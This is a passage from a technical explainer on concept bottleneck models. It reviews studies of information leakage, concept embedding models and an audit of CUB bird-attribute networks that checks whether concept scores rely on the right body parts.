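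Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights that f gave to the concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the leaky network's five most important outputs were also in the independent network's top five. Two independent networks with different random starts shared 4.5, while a leaky network trained without the penalty shared only 2.0. This suggests that the penalty led f to use the named concepts in much the same way as a network without leakage. But comparing the top five reveals little about the other 500 outputs, which together must account for most of the gain of 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts explain only part of the network's answer, but replies that a CBM without leakage can't fully explain the label from an incomplete list either, and is less accurate.

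This is a good argument for someone who wants an accurate network that people can correct, but it is less helpful for working out what a concept score encodes. Unlabelled outputs can hold the extra information separately, whereas the joint knee network could carry it only in the concept score. Corrections don't test g either, because they overwrite its output. If a keyboard score detects monitors, f may still respond correctly when a person enters the true value for *keyboard*. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks that the argument doesn't try to address.

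Even the claim about corrections needs qualifying. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision.

This can happen in a version of the room example where the final label is whether the room has a keyboard. Suppose the keyboard score misses the ten keyboards without a monitor, an unlabelled output switches on for exactly those ten, and f answers "yes" when exactly one of the two outputs is on. All 1,000 answers are right, and the network comes close to meeting both conditions. But if a user corrects the keyboard score for any of the ten, both outputs are on and f's answer changes from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no".

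Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty would discourage this solution, because it tests f with all the concepts corrected. In practice, though, a user will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained networks on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average loss on the final label, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting level at some point. Most of these rises were probably slight, since the worst one for each network averaged only 0.0054. Harm was greater when the attributes explained less of the label.

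Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second penalty:

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

With both penalties, the average worst rise fell to 0.0004, and the share of orders with any rise fell to 51.4%. Accuracy on the bird species stayed at about 78%.

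## A full audit: bird attributes on the CUB dataset

CUB, the collection of bird photographs used in several of the experiments above, is the standard test for CBMs. Saralajew and colleagues applied many of the checks from the earlier sections to networks trained on it. They first checked the labels, then examined whether the species predictions depend on the concept scores, how species information gets into those scores, and which part of the bird affects them.

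### Two sets of labels for the same birds

For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 28 questions about each photograph, such as the colour of the belly, which gave 312 yes-or-no attributes. Five workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph, and the dataset uses the median position. But only one worker judged each photograph's attributes, rating the certainty of each answer from 1 to 4.

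In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues found these answers noisy, since one worker may call a belly red and another rufous. They replaced the answers with a majority vote for each species. For example, if workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow gets the label *black wings*. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Most later studies use these class-level labels, where each class is a species.

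Koh and colleagues' networks predicted about 97% of the class-level labels correctly, and the best of their CBMs identified about 80% of the birds. They took the low error as a sign that the predicted concepts matched the true ones, but noted that spurious correlations can also produce high concept accuracy if the test images are skewed. On average, an attribute is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a baseline that always answers "absent" could score up to about 90%. Caltech warns that CUB shares photographs with ImageNet. Koh and colleagues' networks were first trained on ImageNet, so their training may have included some of the test images.

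### What the labels allow

Saralajew and colleagues first compared the class-level labels with the per-image annotations, which are the workers' original answers. The two agree for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers workers were most certain about removes almost half of the pairs but raises agreement only to 84%, so uncertain answers explain little of the mismatch.

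The disagreements have three main sources. The class-level label marks some attributes as present even when the photograph hides them, such as the colour of legs behind a branch. The majority vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Some workers made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent.

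Saralajew and colleagues argue that a network reporting only what each photograph shows would match about 82% of the class-level labels, so an accuracy of 95% must come partly from recognizing the species, which determines every label. A careful observer could exceed 82%, however, by avoiding mistakes that individual workers made and the majority corrected. Two kinds of network trained only on per-image annotations matched the class-level labels 84% of the time, slightly more often than the workers did. But even a careful observer cannot see attributes that a photograph hides, such as the colour of a hidden leg.

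*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports separate evidence that such labels leak species information. When the annotations depended on the species, a CBM using only one or two concepts per prediction came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network. It could not do so with annotations that did not depend on the species, and with so few concepts, real ones did only slightly better than random words.

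Saralajew and colleagues then measured how well the attributes alone identify a species by giving three kinds of classifier the per-image annotations instead of the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The CBM in their audit identified 72.6%.

An accuracy above 37.5% doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the annotations contain errors and record only whether an attribute is present, while a network's score can also reflect its degree, such as how red a belly is. But at this stage of the audit, the high concept accuracy is no longer good evidence that a network detects the attributes, and about half of the species accuracy is still unexplained.

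### Do the predictions bypass the concept scores?

One possible explanation is that the network predicts the species from something other than its concept scores. An ordinary CBM can't do this, but a concept embedding model (CEM) can. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced CEMs for cases where the named concepts are not enough to predict the final label.

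For each concept i, a CEM computes two lists of numbers from the image, c_i⁺ for when the concept is present and c_i⁻ for when it is absent. From both lists it computes a score p_i between 0 and 1, which it shows to the user as the probability that the concept is present. It then mixes the lists:

c_i = p_i·c_i⁺ + (1 − p_i)·c_i⁻

The label predictor receives these mixtures, called embeddings, rather than the scores. To correct a concept, a user sets p_i to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. During training, the method makes such corrections at random so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

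Both lists depend on the whole image, so they can differ between two birds with the same score. Suppose a gull and a swan both score 1 for *white wings*, but c⁺ is (0.9, 0.1) for the gull and (0.2, 0.8) for the swan. The label predictor can tell the birds apart from this embedding, while a user sees two identical scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the *white wings* embeddings in a trained CEM formed two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for the rest, and that birds of the same species lay close together within each cluster. They regarded this as a sign of rich, meaningful representations, but it also means the embedding for one attribute contains information about the species.

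Saralajew and colleagues measured the bypass by training a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores alone, then subtracting the probe's accuracy from the network's. They did this for a CEM and a jointly trained CBM, each trained once on class-level labels and once on per-image annotations.

| Network and training labels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
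|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, class-level | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, per-image | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, per-image | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM's gap is 7.2 percentage points with class-level labels and 15.3 with per-image annotations. A weak probe is an unlikely cause, because the same kind of probe reached 75.0% and 68.6% when it received the embeddings, about the same accuracy as the CEM. The CBM's gaps of 3.6 and 1.0 points can't come from a bypass of this kind. They may arise because the CBM's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, whereas the probe was fitted afterwards. The CEM's gap is therefore only moderate evidence of a bypass with class-level labels, but strong evidence with per-image annotations.

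The bypass still accounts for only a small part of the accuracy under class-level labels, since the CEM's scores alone identify 69.7% of the birds. Rounding the scores to yes or no hardly changes this accuracy. Rounding removed the leaked information in the earlier keyboard example, but here 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a species. Saralajew and colleagues showed this without a trained probe. They matched the CEM's rounded scores to the species with the closest label list, which identified 70.5% of the birds. On average, the closest list differed from the rounded scores on only about four of the 112 attributes.

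### Restricting what each feature can see

Most of the unexplained species information must therefore be in the concept scores. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues changed the network's design, starting with its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a feature.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, had already built CNNs with small receptive fields, called BagNets. A 3 × 3 filter combines each position with its neighbours, so each layer of such filters widens the area of the image on which a feature depends. In an ordinary 50-layer CNN, that area eventually covers most or all of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position and don't widen the area. Depending on how many they replaced,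 each final feature could depend on a patch at most 33, 17 or 9 pixels across.

Saralajew and colleagues cropped each photograph around the bird and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, so the largest patch covers about 2% of the picture. At each position, their network computes a separate feature vector z_i for every concept and compares it with a learned concept vector v_i. The concept's score is the best match anywhere in the image:

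s_i = max over positions of cos(z_i, v_i)

They trained the network on the class-level labels without a species loss, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the scores. The next table shows the results.

| Network | Patch width | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72% |
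| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 0.74 | 16% |
| BagNet-33, joint training | 33 pixels | 70.6% | 0.72 | 55% |

Going from the whole image to a 33-pixel patch lowers species accuracy by 29 points and concept accuracy by about five. Much of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the small patch. Some of that information may be legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern that spans several colours. Even a network with perfectly grounded concepts would lose accuracy if it could see only 9 pixels at a time. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing from ResNet-50 to a BagNet may alter more than the receptive field.

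The 43% for BagNet-33 is close to the 37.5% from the workers' annotations. This suggests that its scores contain about as much information about species as the attributes do, though not necessarily the same information. When BagNet-33 was trained with per-image labels, the figure was only 25%.

Joint training, which adds a species loss, raised the species accuracy of BagNet-33 from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The species loss pushed the scores away from the concept labels, as one would expect from leakage. In Koh and colleagues' networks, which could see the whole bird, the concept error was slightly lower with joint training than with separate training (3.1% against 3.4%). This is probably because, with class-level labels, a network that can recognize the species can satisfy both losses. Concept accuracy may therefore miss an effect of joint training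 in an ordinary network that it would detect in a restricted one.

The effect of using one shared feature vector for all concepts, instead of a separate one for each, was less clear. Sharing lowered species accuracy from 72% to 65% in ResNet-50 and from 43% to 21% in BagNet-33, and it also made the concepts much less accurate. Under cosine scoring, one vector can't closely match several very different concept vectors at once.

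The other choice is whether the lengths of the vectors affect the score. An ordinary CBM scores a concept by ‖w‖·‖g‖·cos θ, where g is the image's feature vector, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. A long feature vector can therefore push many scores to their extremes at once. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1 in a standard CBM, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. They conclude that the lengths carry species information. However, all the networks in the main comparison ignore length, and the ResNet-50 with a shared vector still reached 65% species accuracy. The drop in species accuracy may therefore be due partly to how the label predictor was trained on the compressed scores.

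Saralajew and colleagues didn't test every combination of these choices. For instance, they tried joint training only on BagNet-33 with separate vectors, so the results can't show how much each choice contributes to the accuracy of an ordinary CBM. The results do show that scores with the same concept names can contain very different amounts of species information.

### Which part of the bird drives the score?

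A concept score can respond to the wrong patch even when the receptive field is small. Brendel and Bethge found that their BagNets often recognized the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

In a BagNet, the highest match for a concept comes from one known patch, so an auditor can check whether that patch lies on the right part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues did this for BagNet-33, counting a match as correct if the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of where Wah and colleagues' workers had marked the part. They included an attribute only if it was present, the network had predicted it, the body part was visible, and the annotation was fairly certain. This left about 68,000 photograph-attribute pairs for the network trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on per-image annotations.

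| Body part named by the attribute | Correct location, class-level training | Correct location, per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the network mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. The head is very useful for telling species apart, and the species determines every label, so the network can predict all of them well from the head. The 80% for head attributes is therefore weaker evidence of grounding than it seems, because a network that looked at the head for every attribute would also score well on head attributes.

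Training on per-image annotations weakened this tendency but did not eliminate it. A stricter test used pairs of attributes with the same description on different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the best patch for each attribute was closer to its own part than to the other. The network trained on class-level labels passed 51.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the one trained on per-image annotations passed 56.9%. Both networks almost never located tails and legs, perhaps because these parts are small and often lie at the edge of the bird.

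Ordinary CBMs do poorly on a similar test. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, placed a 90 × 90 pixel box around the peak of each concept's heatmap and checked whether it contained the right body part. Ordinary CBMs built on eight different networks passed only 12% to 26% of the time, although their heatmaps are less reliable because a deep feature at one position can depend on distant pixels. In one photograph, erasing the bird's head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

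Huang and colleagues also built a CBM that predicts concepts from separate parts of the feature map. Its training encourages concepts about the same body part to use the same region, without using the marked positions of the parts. With an 18-layer CNN, this model passed the box test 62.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the standard CBM. Their species accuracy was almost the same, at 78.6% and 77.2%, so networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in where their concept evidence lies.

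### Blurring the evidence

The location test works only for networks with small receptive fields, so Saralajew and colleagues also used a test that works for any network. For each attribute that was present, they blurred the body part it names and recorded how far the concept score fell. They compared this drop with the drops from blurring a random area and an unrelated body part. Earlier researchers had used similar tests, including one described in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) that sets every pixel in the concept's region to zero.

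| Average fall in the concept score after blurring | BagNet-33 | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| The part the attribute names | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The columns can't be compared directly because BagNet-33's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, and the two networks used different crops and sets of photographs. Within the BagNet-33 column, blurring the named part has about five times the effect of blurring a random area, so the scores respond to local evidence. But blurring an unrelated part has almost two-thirds of the effect of blurring the named part. The head again explains much of this. Blurring it lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their own attributes by only 0.135.

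The CEM's scores fell by almost the same small amount whether the blur covered the right part or an unrelated one. Raman and colleagues had found a similar result for a CEM, with average changes of 0.035 and 0.034, though their average included absent attributes and this test covers only present ones.

The CEM's concept scores may also have fallen so little because a sigmoid's output changes very little near 0 and 1. If the sigmoid's input falls from 6 to 3.5, the score falls only from 0.998 to 0.971, although the network has lost a lot of its evidence. Comparing the inputs to the sigmoid would show whether this happened, but it wouldn't help users, who see only the scores. Blurring the named part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, usually with little sign in the concept score of what had changed.

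If the score for a curved beak reflects the species rather than the beak's shape, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score then supplies a value with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections, so they showed only that one condition for useful corrections is missing.

### Accuracy favours the less grounded network

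In the location test, the BagNet-33 trained on per-image annotations found the right part in 48% of cases overall, compared with 42% for the one trained on class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues also measured both networks' accuracy on both sets of labels.

| BagNet-33 trained on | Accuracy on class-level labels | Accuracy on per-image annotations | Right part located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level labels | 90.4% | 80.0% | 42% |
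| Per-image annotations | 77.7% | 74.8% | 48% |

The less grounded network is more accurate on both sets of annotations, even the one that describes what a worker saw in each photograph. A network can also guess those annotations well from the species, and the cleaner class-level labels probably make the species easier to learn. Some of the difference could also come from where each network's threshold for "present" falls. But someone who chose between the two networks by concept accuracy would pick the one that more often relies on the head to predict wing attributes.
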